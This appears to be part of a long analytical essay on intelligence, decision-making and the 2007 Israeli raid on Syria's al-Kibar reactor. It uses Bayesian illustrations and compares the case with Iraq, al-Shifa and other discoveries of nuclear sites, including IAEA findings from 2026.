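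Abrams, Cohen and Edelman had taken part in the deliberations as officials. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011), they supported Hayden on the main point, that he had made clear to the president's advisers that he thought the reactor was connected to nuclear weapons. They also accused Woodward of leaving out three other Syrian sites that the CIA suspected of links to al-Kibar. Syria had refused the IAEA access to all three.

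Their most useful observation is that for years analysts had low confidence that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work at all, and that this confidence became high after Israel produced the photographs. This can be consistent with the 2008 briefing, according to which the agencies judged as early as 2003 that the contacts were probably nuclear. Analysts can judge something probable while having low confidence in that judgement, and in this case the judgement turned out to be right.

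The accounts of what Hayden told Bush differ less than the columns suggest. Woodward says Hayden stressed the uncertainty, while Hayden himself and Abrams and colleagues say he stated his belief, and he could easily have done both. It is harder to know what Bush took from Hayden's report. According to Woodward, Bush wrote in his memoirs that the report had clarified his decision, and he told the Israeli prime minister that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies said it was a weapons programme. Hayden says they had said exactly that. Bush seems to have taken a low level of confidence as doubt about the conclusion.

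Bush may have had other reasons. Zenko writes that his main concern was the risk of a second pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country, while Brookings argues that the agencies were unwilling, after Iraq, to support another big military operation based mostly on intelligence. Zenko's explanation is more convincing because Hayden's agency did give a judgement. If Zenko is right, the low confidence level gave Bush a good public reason for a decision he would probably have reached anyway.

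Someone who hears a confidence level can avoid the misunderstanding by asking how likely the analysts think the judgement is to be true and what kind of evidence would change their minds. In June 2007 the answers might have been "very likely" and "a reprocessing plant", and Bush would have learned much more from them than from the word "low".

### When a search finds nothing

Jeffrey Lewis objected to the reasoning itself. He could not see why the failure to find a fuel or reprocessing plant "was reassuring to anyone", since the agencies might not have known where to look. He mentioned a 1978 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of the US Congress, whose title raised the possibility that a state could build a reprocessing plant quickly and in secret. If the president would act only on proof of such a plant, Lewis wrote, he was at a loss.

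Whether he was right depends on how often a search would miss a plant that existed. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody in 2007 is known to have used them. Suppose that before the search an observer is 90 percent sure that Syria has a weapons programme with a hidden plant. Out of 100 such cases, 90 have a plant and 10 do not.

If the search misses a hidden plant 70 percent of the time, it finds nothing in 63 of the 90 cases with a plant and in all 10 cases without one. A plant exists in 63 of those 73 cases, so the observer should now be about 86 percent sure there is one, only slightly less than before. If the search misses only 10 percent of hidden plants, it finds nothing in 9 of the 90 cases with a plant and in the same 10 without one. A plant then exists in 9 of 19 cases, so the observer should be about 47 percent sure.

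In general, if *p* is the belief before the search and *m* is the share of hidden plants that the search would miss, the belief after an empty search is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

The formula assumes that the search never reports a plant that does not exist. When *m* is close to 1, the search will almost certainly find nothing, so finding nothing should not change anyone's mind. Lewis was in effect arguing that *m* was high, while anyone reassured that no plants had been found was assuming, perhaps without noticing, that it was low.

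There was good reason to side with Lewis. American analysts had found the al-Kibar building on satellite pictures but could not tell what it was until they received photographs of the inside. A reprocessing plant might have been just as hard to recognise. It also did not need to be running yet, because a reactor must operate for some time before there is anything to reprocess, and an idle plant does not emit the gases that can reveal a working one.

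Hayden was more optimistic about what his agency could detect. In his 2008 speech he said that his analysts would soon have recognised the reactor even without the foreign report that identified it, because Syria laid large cooling pipes to the Euphrates in the spring of 2007. That is easy to say in hindsight, and even if it is true, it concerns a nearly complete reactor beside a river. It is little evidence of the chance of finding a chemical plant at an unknown place elsewhere in the country.

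The calculation also assumes that any weapons programme would include a hidden plant, a weakness that matters particularly for Syria. Syria could have intended to make bombs without yet having built the plant, which it would not need until the reactor had run. As another illustration, the 90 percent could be divided into 60 percent for a programme with a finished plant and 30 percent for one without, with the remaining 10 percent still for no programme.

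| | Before the search | After an empty search that misses 70% of plants | After an empty search that misses 10% of plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme with a finished plant | 60% | 51% | 13% |
| Programme, plant not yet built | 30% | 37% | 65% |
| No weapons programme | 10% | 12% | 22% |
| Any weapons programme | 90% | 88% | 78% |

Even when the excellent search in the last column finds nothing, the observer is still 78 percent sure of a weapons programme. The search has nearly ruled out a finished reprocessing plant, and most of that belief has moved to the possibility that Syria has yet to build one. An empty search in 2007 was therefore weak evidence about what the reactor was for. If the search was good, it would have been strong evidence about how soon Syria could have a bomb, because Syria would first have had to build the plant.

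Lewis suspected that the officials had left something out of their accounts, perhaps a technical finding that Syria had no fuel for the reactor and no reasonable prospect of getting any. He also wondered how anyone could be confident of that, a question inspectors partly answered fifteen years later.

### What inspectors found in 2026

The IAEA judged in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and IAEA (2025) repeats that assessment. Its board declared Syria in breach of its obligations the same year, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and Assad's government never gave a proper account of the site. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three places connected with al-Kibar. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from one of them contained particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in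 making reactor fuel. Assad fell in December 2024, and after a meeting in June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave the agency unrestricted access to sites in Syria.

On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about a previously undeclared site. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, went there in August. The Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026) describes inspectors tearing down walls and squeezing through narrow passages to reach boxes of nuclear material. They verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. A Yongbyon-type reactor holds roughly 50 tonnes, so the rods were about one full load.

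The confidential report that the agency sent to member states on 1 September listed three things Syria should have declared: the reactor under construction, a plant that had made its fuel, and the place where the fuel was stored. Excavation at al-Kibar had also uncovered cooling equipment "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". Al-Monitor (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it had resolved its outstanding questions. On 9 September the board ended the finding of non-compliance without objection (Shafaq News, *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute*, 2026).

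The report also described three places "functionally related" to the reactor. They are probably the three that the CIA had suspected, since the number and the history of refused access both match. Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* lists their uses. One was for converting uranium or making fuel, and another stored construction material. The last also stored material and was intended for "planned reprocessing activities". (This article dates the inspections to August 2024, when Assad was still in power. They took place in August 2026; the sampling of 2024 may have caused the confusion.)

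These findings answer the two questions that the CIA had left unanswered. In 2007 American agencies had found neither a fuel plant nor a reprocessing plant, and in June of that year the two gaps in their evidence looked the same. Syria did have a fuel plant, which the agencies had missed. On the evidence so far, reprocessing was only planned, so they may have found no reprocessing plant because none existed.

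The discovery of fuel rods in 2026 does not show when Syria made them. It is reasonable to infer that much of the fuel existed by the time of the raid, because Syria had little reason to make fuel for a reactor that Israel had destroyed. If that inference is right, a judgement that Syria had no prospect of fuelling the reactor, which Lewis imagined as the missing piece, would have been badly wrong.

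The material also stayed out of inspectors' reach for almost nineteen years. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) quotes a joint statement in which Syria's foreign minister said that his country had raised the matter "on its own initiative". But Ynet (2026) suggests that the store may be Site 99, whose entrances Israel bombed soon after Assad fell, according to Israeli officials. If so, Israel had found it by late 2024. Either way, American agencies did not know in 2007 where Syria made or kept its fuel, which is the best available evidence that such searches miss a lot.

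The first of the four judgements was right beyond reasonable dispute. The 2026 findings add little on North Korea's role, which press accounts still describe as a matter of belief. They provide more evidence about the reactor's purpose, though some of it is weak. The 55 tonnes of fuel rods prove that Syria meant to run the reactor, but not what for, since every reactor needs fuel. The planned reprocessing is much stronger evidence of a weapons purpose, because Syria had no nuclear power stations and little peaceful use for separated plutonium. Grossi said that the reactor's design was very efficient for making material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". None of the accounts of the agency's report mentions warhead design or testing.

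So the case for a Syrian weapons programme is stronger than it was, and Hayden's belief now looks sound. That does not show that "low confidence" was an error in 2007. The label described the evidence the agencies had then, and they had very little on anything except the reactor. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain has not made a mistake if it rains. Only a long series of such judgements could show whether the CIA's low-confidence claims come true too often, and al-Kibar is one case. The more reasonable criticism is that the label, though accurate about the evidence, gave the president the wrong idea of what his agencies believed.

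### The opposite error: Iraq and al-Shifa

Hayden was cautious because of Iraq. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and the United States invaded in March 2003 partly on that basis. The estimate was a false positive, as searchers found no active nuclear programme after the invasion. Hayden called it "a clean swing and a miss" and insisted that the agencies had made the mistake without pressure from the White House. Brookings blames the administration for exaggerating and distorting the intelligence. Both accounts can be true, since a government can exaggerate an estimate that is already wrong.

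The error lay mostly in the inference. Part of the nuclear case concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The tubes and the orders were real. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were better suited to artillery rockets. Because an agency can authenticate an object and still be wrong about its purpose, the al-Kibar analysts needed a separate argument for what the reactor was for, even after the photographs had passed every test.

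Iraq also shows the value of a good search. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and could visit the suspected sites. In early March 2003 the IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Inspectors on the ground with wide access should miss far fewer plants than a satellite does, which changes the result of the first calculation above from 86 percent to 47 percent. The American government gave the inspectors' findings almost no weight.

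A suspect government's behaviour is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it seems. Abrams and colleagues called Syria's clean-up of the ruins and its obstruction of the IAEA "confirmation of its non-peaceful intentions". But Hayden, defending a similar inference about Iran in 2008, admitted that one could call Saddam Hussein just as confrontational, and Saddam turned out not to have the weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a government with a weapons programme obstructs inspectors nine times in ten, and one without a programme does so six times in ten, out of pride or to hide something else. Obstruction should then raise an even chance of a programme to only 60 percent.

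Abrams and colleagues drew a different lesson from Iraq. They pointed out that in 1991 the world had greatly underestimated how close Saddam Hussein was to a bomb. That underestimate and the overestimate of 2003 were both real errors. Officials who remember 1991 will want to act on incomplete evidence about the next case, while those who remember 2003 will want to wait, but neither error is evidence about Syria.

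The United States attacked the al-Shifa factory in Sudan on much less evidence. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum. The chief physical evidence against the plant was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected nearby. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also alleged links between the plant and Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda.

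The plant made medicines, and American officials knew little about it, not even who owned it. The owner, Salah Idris, later commissioned tests that found no trace of EMPTA, and in 1999 the United States unfroze his assets without admitting a mistake. Some of the officials responsible continued to defend the choice of target. The 9/11 Commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

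The conclusion drawn from that sample depended on the agent having taken the soil from the right place, the laboratory having identified the chemical correctly, and the chemical having come from the factory. Even then, the chemical might have been stored at the site or passed through it rather than made there. At al-Kibar, by contrast, analysts had dozens of photographs to check against one another.

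A second sample can make a positive finding much more reliable. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10 out of 100 suspected factories handle the chemical, and that a soil test detects it at nine in ten of those but also gives a false alarm at one in ten of the others. The test comes back positive at 9 factories that handle the chemical and 9 that do not, so a single positive result is right half the time. If a second, independent test at the same factory is also positive, the chance that the factory handles the chemical rises to 90 percent. To be independent, the second test needs a different collector and a different laboratory; otherwise it may repeat the first one's mistake.

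Washington struck without that second test. It had already decided to attack, and roughly when, because of the embassy bombings, so the soil sample explains why a factory in Khartoum was among the targets but not the timing of the attack.

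## Choosing a response: strike, ultimatum, exposure or inspection

By the middle of June 2007, the few senior American officials who knew about al-Kibar had all seen the same intelligence. They agreed that the building was a reactor and that it should never start running, but they disagreed about how to stop it. Vice President Cheney wanted the United States to bomb it, while Elliott Abrams, the deputy national security adviser, wanted Israel to do so. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and Robert Gates, the defense secretary, opposed any strike.

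### The debate in Washington

In *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013), Abrams, who took the notes at the president's meetings, recalls that officials soon gave up on sabotage because nobody could see how to get enough explosive to the site without a military attack. In Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director*, Hayden says he had the same doubt about sending commandos and feared that Syria would capture them. General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured President Bush that an air raid would not be much of a military challenge.

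Cheney argued for an American raid mainly because of what other governments would learn from it. After North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, Bush had warned that he would hold it fully accountable for passing nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. According to *Red Light, Green Light*, Doran's review of a book on the raid, Cheney thought the United States now had to back up that warning, and he had Iran in mind as well as North Korea. After Cheney made his case on 17 June, Bush asked whether anyone agreed, and nobody raised a hand.

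Abrams kept his own hand down because he wanted Israel to carry out the raid. Israel had failed to defeat Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, in their 2006 war, and the Palestinian movement Hamas had just seized Gaza. He thought that bombing the reactor would restore Israel's reputation for strength, while an American raid would suggest that Israel had lost the nerve it showed when it bombed Osirak. He also argued that an American raid would provoke hostility in the Islamic world while American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. He later admitted that he had not expected any such reaction but had thought the argument worth using.

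Gates opposed an American attack largely because of Iraq. Makovsky reports that he told a colleague, half in jest, that every administration gets one pre-emptive war against a Muslim country and that this one had already had its war. He also wanted Bush to restrain Israel, even if that put the whole relationship at stake. Rice feared that a raid would lead to war with both Syria and Hezbollah, and the 2006 war had shaken her faith in the Israeli army. She also wanted to protect the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and a Middle East peace conference planned for later that year. Bombing a reactor that North Korea had helped to build could have damaged both. Abrams, who opposed her in the debate, suspected that she also wanted to keep Israel dependent on the United States, but he offered this only as a theory.

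The CIA and the Mossad disagreed about how Syria would react to a strike. International pressure had forced President Assad to withdraw his army from Lebanon in 2005, and CIA analysts thought he could not bear another humiliation and would go to war. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, thought Assad would do nothing as long as the attacker kept quiet, because retaliating would mean admitting he had secretly built a reactor in breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

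Hayden's analysts favoured an ultimatum. The United States would publish the photographs, give Syria a few days or weeks to dismantle the reactor in front of IAEA inspectors, and bomb it if Syria refused. The one weak point Hayden saw was that Assad would have time to take some of the 7,000 Americans in Syria hostage.

Olmert visited Washington on 19 June and tried to persuade Bush to attack. Bush was worried that the CIA had found no team working on a warhead. Olmert replied that Syria did not need a missile. According to an excerpt from *Shadow Strike*, the book by the Israeli journalist Yaakov Katz that Doran reviewed, he said that if 35 Syrian aircraft took off together and two carried nuclear bombs, one might get through. This was a fair answer about missiles, but Syria would still have had to separate the plutonium and build a bomb for the aircraft to carry.

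The CIA had only "low confidence" that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, which made an attack harder to defend in public, and Bush concluded that the danger was not imminent. On 12 July he chose diplomacy, but accounts of his plan differ. In Makovsky's account, an envoy would have taken Assad an ultimatum, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would have overseen the reactor's dismantling. Abrams remembers a plan to expose the reactor at the IAEA in Vienna and then go to the Security Council, with force in reserve. In Doran's version, Rice and Olmert would have announced the referral together in Jerusalem.

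An envoy can set a deadline, while a referral to the IAEA and the Security Council moves only as fast as the other members allow. Abrams expected Russia to protect Syria in the Security Council and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, to look for a deal. Bush wrote in his memoir that he wanted diplomacy "backed by the threat of force", but none of these accounts includes a date after which the United States would have attacked.

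Bush phoned Olmert with the decision on 13 July. By Abrams's account, Olmert said immediately that he could not accept it and that Israel would act, though he left the timing open. Doran quotes Bush as replying, "We will not get in your way." Bush then told his staff to drop the diplomatic plan and keep silent. Abrams wondered afterwards whether Bush had wanted this outcome all along, but Bush's conduct shows only that he was willing to tolerate an Israeli raid.

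### Why the ultimatum looked worse from Israel

Olmert objected that an ultimatum would give Syria time to stall until the reactor was running, and that it would cost Israel the advantage of surprise. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that advantage. Let *s* be the chance that a surprise raid destroys the reactor, *q* the chance that Syria gives in to an ultimatum, and *r* the chance that a raid still succeeds after an ultimatum has failed. The ultimatum then gets rid of the reactor with probability

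*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*,

which is at least as good as the surprise raid when *q* is at least (*s* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise raid would work 95 percent of the time. If a raid after a failed ultimatum would still work 90 percent of the time, issuing the ultimatum first is as likely to succeed as the surprise raid if Syria is 50 percent likely to give in. If the later raid would work only half the time, Syria would have to be 90 percent likely to give in.

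The United States and Israel had reason to use different values of *r*. Hayden thought American stealth bombers could deal with Syria's air defences, so a warning would have hampered an American strike relatively little. Israel had a smaller air force and was counting on Syria leaving the site undefended. Other losses from a warning would have affected both countries equally, since an operating reactor or a kindergarten next door would deter any attacker.

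The formula leaves out the risk of war. If Syria gives in to an ultimatum, nobody has to bomb the reactor, so a government that fears war as much as Rice did can reasonably choose an ultimatum even if it is less likely to work. Olmert thought Syria would probably not retaliate, and he called the reactor a threat to Israel's existence, so he put less weight on avoiding a raid and more on being certain of the result.

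### Barak's case for delay

Israel's leaders agreed that the reactor had to be destroyed but argued bitterly over when. After the photographs arrived in March, Olmert had a small team check them, and it advised him to destroy the reactor without delay. In *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor*, which is based partly on interviews with the participants, Wertman (2022) adds that Israel's atomic energy committee thought bombing a running reactor would endanger millions of people along the Euphrates. The army wanted to act by September or October, partly to avoid a winter war if Syria retaliated.

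Ehud Barak became defence minister in mid-June. In *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor* (2022), he writes that he found two plans nearly ready and thought both inadequate. The first was a massive air attack, nicknamed "Fat Shkedi" after the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi. It would destroy the reactor but also engage Syria's air force and air defences, which would make the attack impossible to deny and might start a war. The second was very discreet but might leave the reactor standing. Barak demanded a discreet plan that would also destroy the reactor, with the large attack held ready in case the secret got out.

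About a week later, Shkedi sketched a plan for a smaller raid for him on a napkin. Israel eventually used this plan, which became known as "Lean Shkedi". Barak also prepared for war. An American ship delivered 35,000 tons of munitions and spare parts in August, and he ordered the army to have its discreet options ready by 1 September.

Barak based his argument for waiting on two answers officials gave him on his first day. They said that the reactor would be hot in around three months, and that Israel would certainly know if the window began to close earlier. Three months from 18 June was mid-September, so his target date left a margin of about two weeks. The second answer was more doubtful, because no visible construction remained after early August. Any warning would have had to come from another kind of source, which Barak does not identify.

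Olmert's circle suspected Barak of stalling so that he could lead the operation and take the credit if Olmert fell. A commission was due to publish its final report on the 2006 war, and its interim report had already damaged Olmert. A poll in mid-June gave Olmert's party 11 seats, down from 29, and Barak's party 29, up from 19. Barak calls the accusation "complete nonsense". Shkedi, whose plans Barak had rejected, also found it hard to believe that a former prime minister would act that way over such a threat.

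His motives remain uncertain, but the military reasons he gave were real, and Israel flew a raid that planners developed after he intervened. He is less convincing when he says that events proved him right because the reactor had not started by September. In early August nobody could have been sure that it would not start that month, so waiting may have been too risky even though it worked.

The quarrel came to a head on 1 August in the security cabinet, the group of ministers that must approve any step likely to lead to war. A general began to read out the army's recommendation to strike as soon as possible. Barak ordered him to stop, saying that officers could not bring the cabinet a recommendation their own minister had not seen. Olmert took the general's notes and read them out himself.

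A week later, Olmert told ministers that Assad had boasted in public that the regional balance of power would change within months, and presented this as proof that the reactor was about to start. It was poor evidence, since leaders often make such boasts. Wertman also writes that by the end of August the leadership had soil samples from the site containing tiny traces of uranium, and took them as another sign that start-up was near. The traces suggested that uranium had been at or near the site, but did not show when the reactor would be loaded. They may not have been new by then, because Makovsky dates the commandos' sampling mission to June.

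### Did fear of a leak set the date?

Several accounts say that Israel attacked when it did because the story was about to come out. Raddatz (2007) reported this in *High Level Debate Stalled Syria Air Strike* on ABC News within a month of the raid. Abrams says the same, and The Jewish Chronicle's *Operation Orchard* gives it as part of the reason.

The accounts disagree about what the warning was. The Jerusalem Post's *After a decade Israel admits* reports that Fox News had asked the Pentagon for information under the Freedom of Information Act. Melman (2018), in *Outside the Box*, writes that an American journalist asked questions at an Israeli embassy reception and that the cabinet met 24 hours later. He also reports a rumour that Dagan had arranged the tip himself to push the ministers into a decision.

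The order of events counts against the strong version of this story. By Wertman's account, Olmert told his commanders on 31 August that the cabinet would meet on 5 September to approve the operation, and news of the journalist's query reached Israel only on 4 September. Barak also says that he and Olmert had agreed on the meeting around 1 September. Barak has an interest in playing down leaks, because they were the main danger of the delay he had insisted on. But Wertman took the date partly from the memoirs of Olmert, who was Barak's opponent and disagreed with him about nearly everything else.

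The query could still have affected the choice of night. Wertman reports that the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, told the cabinet the aircraft had to go that night in case the news broke. Barak says the plan was always to attack within hours of the vote, because the vote might leak, and that the units had already been told to be ready. On either account, fear of exposure shortened the gap between decision and attack, but it probably brought the operation forward by a few days at most.

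Barak had also heard such warnings before. In early August, Dagan told ministers that the Americans had shared the secret with British intelligence and that Israel should strike at once. A week later he warned of a leak from American sources. Barak discounted both warnings, and neither leak happened. About 2,000 people knew of the reactor by the time of the raid, according to Doran, so the fear of a leak was reasonable. But it was no stronger a reason to strike on 5 September than it had been a month earlier.

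Raddatz also reported that Israel had planned to strike in the week of 14 July and held off at American urging. A July date fits the Israeli accounts, since the generals were pressing for an attack within weeks when Barak arrived. But her sources were American officials, who may have credited their own government with a delay that Barak did at least as much to cause. In the 2018 statement quoted by WGBH, the Israeli army said that intelligence indicating the reactor would start up towards the end of 2007 had prompted the attack.

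### The raid and Syria's silence

On 5 September, every minister in the security cabinet voted for the operation except Avi Dichter, the minister for internal security. He abstained because he wanted the full cabinet to decide when and how to strike. The others left that decision to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, who chose the "Lean Shkedi" plan for the same night. Eight aircraft jammed Syria's air defences and dropped 17 tons of explosives. The pilots had orders not to shoot down Syrian aircraft unless they interfered. The bombs killed at least ten workers, and perhaps three dozen.

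Israel said nothing publicly about the strike. Its psychologists had advised that Assad would be less likely to retaliate if he could deny that anything important had happened, and Israeli officials called this a "zone of denial". Syria said its defences had driven off Israeli aircraft, which had dropped munitions on empty land. Assad later told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. He put his missile forces on high alert but did not fire. By February 2008, Syria was in indirect peace talks with Israel. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts the near-total silence of foreign governments with the outcry over Osirak in 1981.

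Hayden has since said that Dagan was right about Assad and that his own analysts were wrong. That is generous to Dagan, because the two predictions were about different attacks. The analysts were considering an open raid by American bombers, while Dagan was assuming a secret one. Dagan's prediction proved correct, but the analysts' prediction was never tested because the American raid did not happen.

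Cheney and Olmert both wanted the reactor destroyed, but their purposes conflicted. When they dined together on 19 June, Olmert said that if Israel bombed it, the United States should stay silent so as not to provoke Assad. Cheney answered that everyone had to know about the strike, or Iran would learn nothing. Publicising a strike makes it a better warning to other states but also makes war more likely. After the raid, Cheney again argued for disclosure, but Rice wanted to protect the talks with North Korea. Bush kept the secret until April 2008, by which time CIA analysts had concluded that Assad would not go to war.

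### Four discoveries that led to no strike

In the summer of 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for an underground nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington on 6 August and made the accusation public two days later. American satellites confirmed the finding. The United States and its allies pressed South Africa not to test, and France had particular influence because it was building South Africa's first nuclear power station. On 23 August President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test a nuclear device and had said it did not intend to develop one.

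The pressure led South Africa to cancel the test and abandon the site, but the country continued to enrich uranium and built six bombs, which it dismantled before admitting to them in 1993. Its officials later said the 1977 test would have used a dummy core, because they did not yet have enough highly enriched uranium. Bombing the site would have achieved very little, since it consisted mainly of two deep shafts, and the enrichment plant was hundreds of miles away near Pretoria. The Soviet Union was keenest to act, but it would have had to attack a state with close ties to the West, and the Western powers could stop the test without force.

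In 1998, American intelligence agencies noticed thousands of workers digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, about 25 miles from the reactor at Yongbyon. The agencies suspected a hidden reactor or reprocessing plant, which would have broken a 1994 agreement freezing the country's plutonium production. The New York Times reported the suspicion on 17 August. North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit. After months of talks it agreed to let Americans in, and the United States provided large amounts of food aid, which it described as humanitarian.

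The American team that visited Kumchang-ri in May 1999 found an unfinished and empty network of tunnels. North Korea had had nine months to remove equipment, but it could not easily have changed the tunnels' shape, and the State Department concluded that they were not suited to a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. A second visit a year later found no change. The visits settled the question only for that site. North Korea was pursuing uranium enrichment elsewhere, and the United States confronted it over that in 2002.

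The United States could have bombed the suspected site at Kumchang-ri, but a strike would have ended the 1994 agreement and endangered Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. Three days after the newspaper story, the same administration attacked al-Shifa on thin evidence, but Sudan had no comparable means of retaliating. The quality of the evidence cannot explain why the administration bombed al-Shifa and negotiated over Kumchang-ri.

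An Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the plant at Natanz at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. The source of its information remains disputed. The group described the site as a nuclear fuel plant, and private analysts using satellite pictures identified it as an enrichment plant that December. When ElBaradei visited in February 2003, Iran was installing centrifuges in a pilot plant and building underground halls for about 50,000 more. Iran argued that its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare the plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Inspectors soon found earlier nuclear work that Iran clearly should have declared.

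Britain, France and Germany then negotiated a suspension of enrichment, which lasted with interruptions until early 2006. The United States was about to invade Iraq when ElBaradei made his visit and had little desire for a second war. The plant was also far from producing material for a bomb, and inspectors could watch it being built.

Western intelligence services found the enrichment plant at Fordow while Iran was still building it inside a mountain near Qom. American officials later said they had followed it for several years. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant in a brief letter, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Four days later the American, British and French leaders jointly announced the discovery. Inspectors arrived in late October and found no centrifuges in place. Tougher sanctions followed. Makovsky notes that the plant's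 depth made an attack more likely to fail than the one on al-Kibar, and Iran could have retaliated directly or through Hezbollah.

### What separated the cases

| Discovery | Target | Retaliation feared | Inspectors | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | One unprotected building in a desert | War with Syria and Hezbollah, though Israel thought it unlikely | None before the raid | Held for six months |
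| Kalahari, 1977 | Two remote shafts, far from the enrichment plant | Little military danger, but a high political cost | None | Moscow ended it within days |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998 | Tunnels inside a mountain | Artillery fire on Seoul | American team after nine months | A newspaper ended it |
| Natanz, 2002 | A large plant, partly underground | Attacks on American forces and Gulf shipping | IAEA after six months | An exile group ended it |
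| Fordow, 2009 | Halls deep inside a mountain | The same, and attacks by Hezbollah | IAEA after one month | Western governments kept it for years, then ended it |

One raid on al-Kibar could destroy the only reactor Syria was known to be building for plutonium, while no single raid would have done as much damage to South Africa's programme in 1977. This difference mattered more than al-Kibar's remoteness, which made the site easier to attack because few civilians lived nearby and few Syrians would see the ruins. The Kalahari site was at least as remote, and Natanz also lies in thinly populated country.

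Secrecy was probably necessary for the kind of raid Israel carried out, since both the surprise and Assad's silence afterwards depended on it. But secrecy alone was not enough to produce a strike, as the United States kept what it knew about Fordow secret for years and then chose to publish it.

Expected retaliation distinguishes the cases better. North Korea and Iran could do serious harm in return, and their enemies believed they could. The pattern holds even within the al-Kibar case, where American analysts expected a war and the United States held back, while Israel expected no retaliation and attacked. Inspectors' access is harder to treat as a cause, because it was partly a result of the response chosen. Iran and North Korea admitted inspectors after exposure and pressure, and nobody tried either on Syria before the raid.

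Five cases are too few to show how much each factor counted, and the decision-makers also differed. Israel had the Begin doctrine and had discovered the reactor in a neighbouring country. In the other cases, a superpower was judging a more distant threat.

### When governments disclose what they know

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied why a government that finds a secret nuclear programme sometimes hides the discovery. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), they argue that publicity can weaken the rules it is meant to defend. If other states learn of a violation that nobody can reverse, some may decide that the rules are failing, and others may feel threatened and start programmes of their own. In an earlier presentation, in *Spotlight* (2014), they reduce the decision to whether the violator will comply if exposed and whether exposure is likely to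 set off violations by others. A government should publish its discovery unless the violator will not comply and the risk of further violations is high.

The Kalahari case fits this rule, as South Africa backed down over the test after Moscow exposed it. Al-Kibar fits less well. Olmert expected Syria to defy an ultimatum, but he said he wanted secrecy to preserve surprise and avoid delay, not because publicity would encourage other states to build bombs. The raid reversed the violation, so under this rule the United States should have published the intelligence immediately afterwards. It waited because disclosure might have provoked Assad, a danger the two questions don't cover.

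Governments also hide intelligence to protect the people and methods that produced it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international organisation can help if it can use sensitive information without revealing it. According to PoliSciData's summary of their findings, governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA when it became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA also gained wider inspection powers from the late 1990s, which could have caused the same fall. Sharing carries risks for the inspectors too. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations inspections in Iraq as cover for spying, which damaged the inspectors' credibility. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts dangers on both sides but considers sharing critical to effective verification.

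Dagan may have refused to let the Americans publish the photographs in 2007 partly to protect a source, because Syria could have worked out whose computer they came from. That cannot have been the main reason for long, since the United States published some of them the following April. The Americans briefed the IAEA at the same time, and ElBaradei complained that the information had come too late and that Israel had bombed the site before his inspectors could check it.

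Syria let inspectors visit for one day in June 2008, after it had cleared the ruins. The IAEA did not reach a conclusion about the building until 2011 (Hibbs, 2011, *Syria's Nuclear Transgressions*). An inspection in spring 2007 would have been far simpler, because the building was still standing and anyone inside would have seen the reactor. But Syria would have had to let inspectors in, and Olmert was sure it would stall.

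## Deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence

A government that cannot send inspectors into a suspect site has to decide on the evidence it already has. It can strike and risk destroying something harmless, or hold back and risk leaving a real weapons programme alone. More evidence would reduce both risks, but the site may become harder to attack while the government collects it. A short calculation shows how these risks trade off, and two game-theoretic models add the other side's choices. The probabilities and losses in all the calculations are hypothetical.

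### How sure a government needs to be

Let *b* be the government's belief, expressed as a probability, that a dangerous programme exists. Let C_false be what a mistaken strike costs compared with leaving the site alone, and C_missed what a missed programme costs compared with striking it. Striking then has an expected loss of (1 − *b*) × C_false, and holding back has an expected loss of *b* × C_missed. Striking is the better choice when

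*b* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

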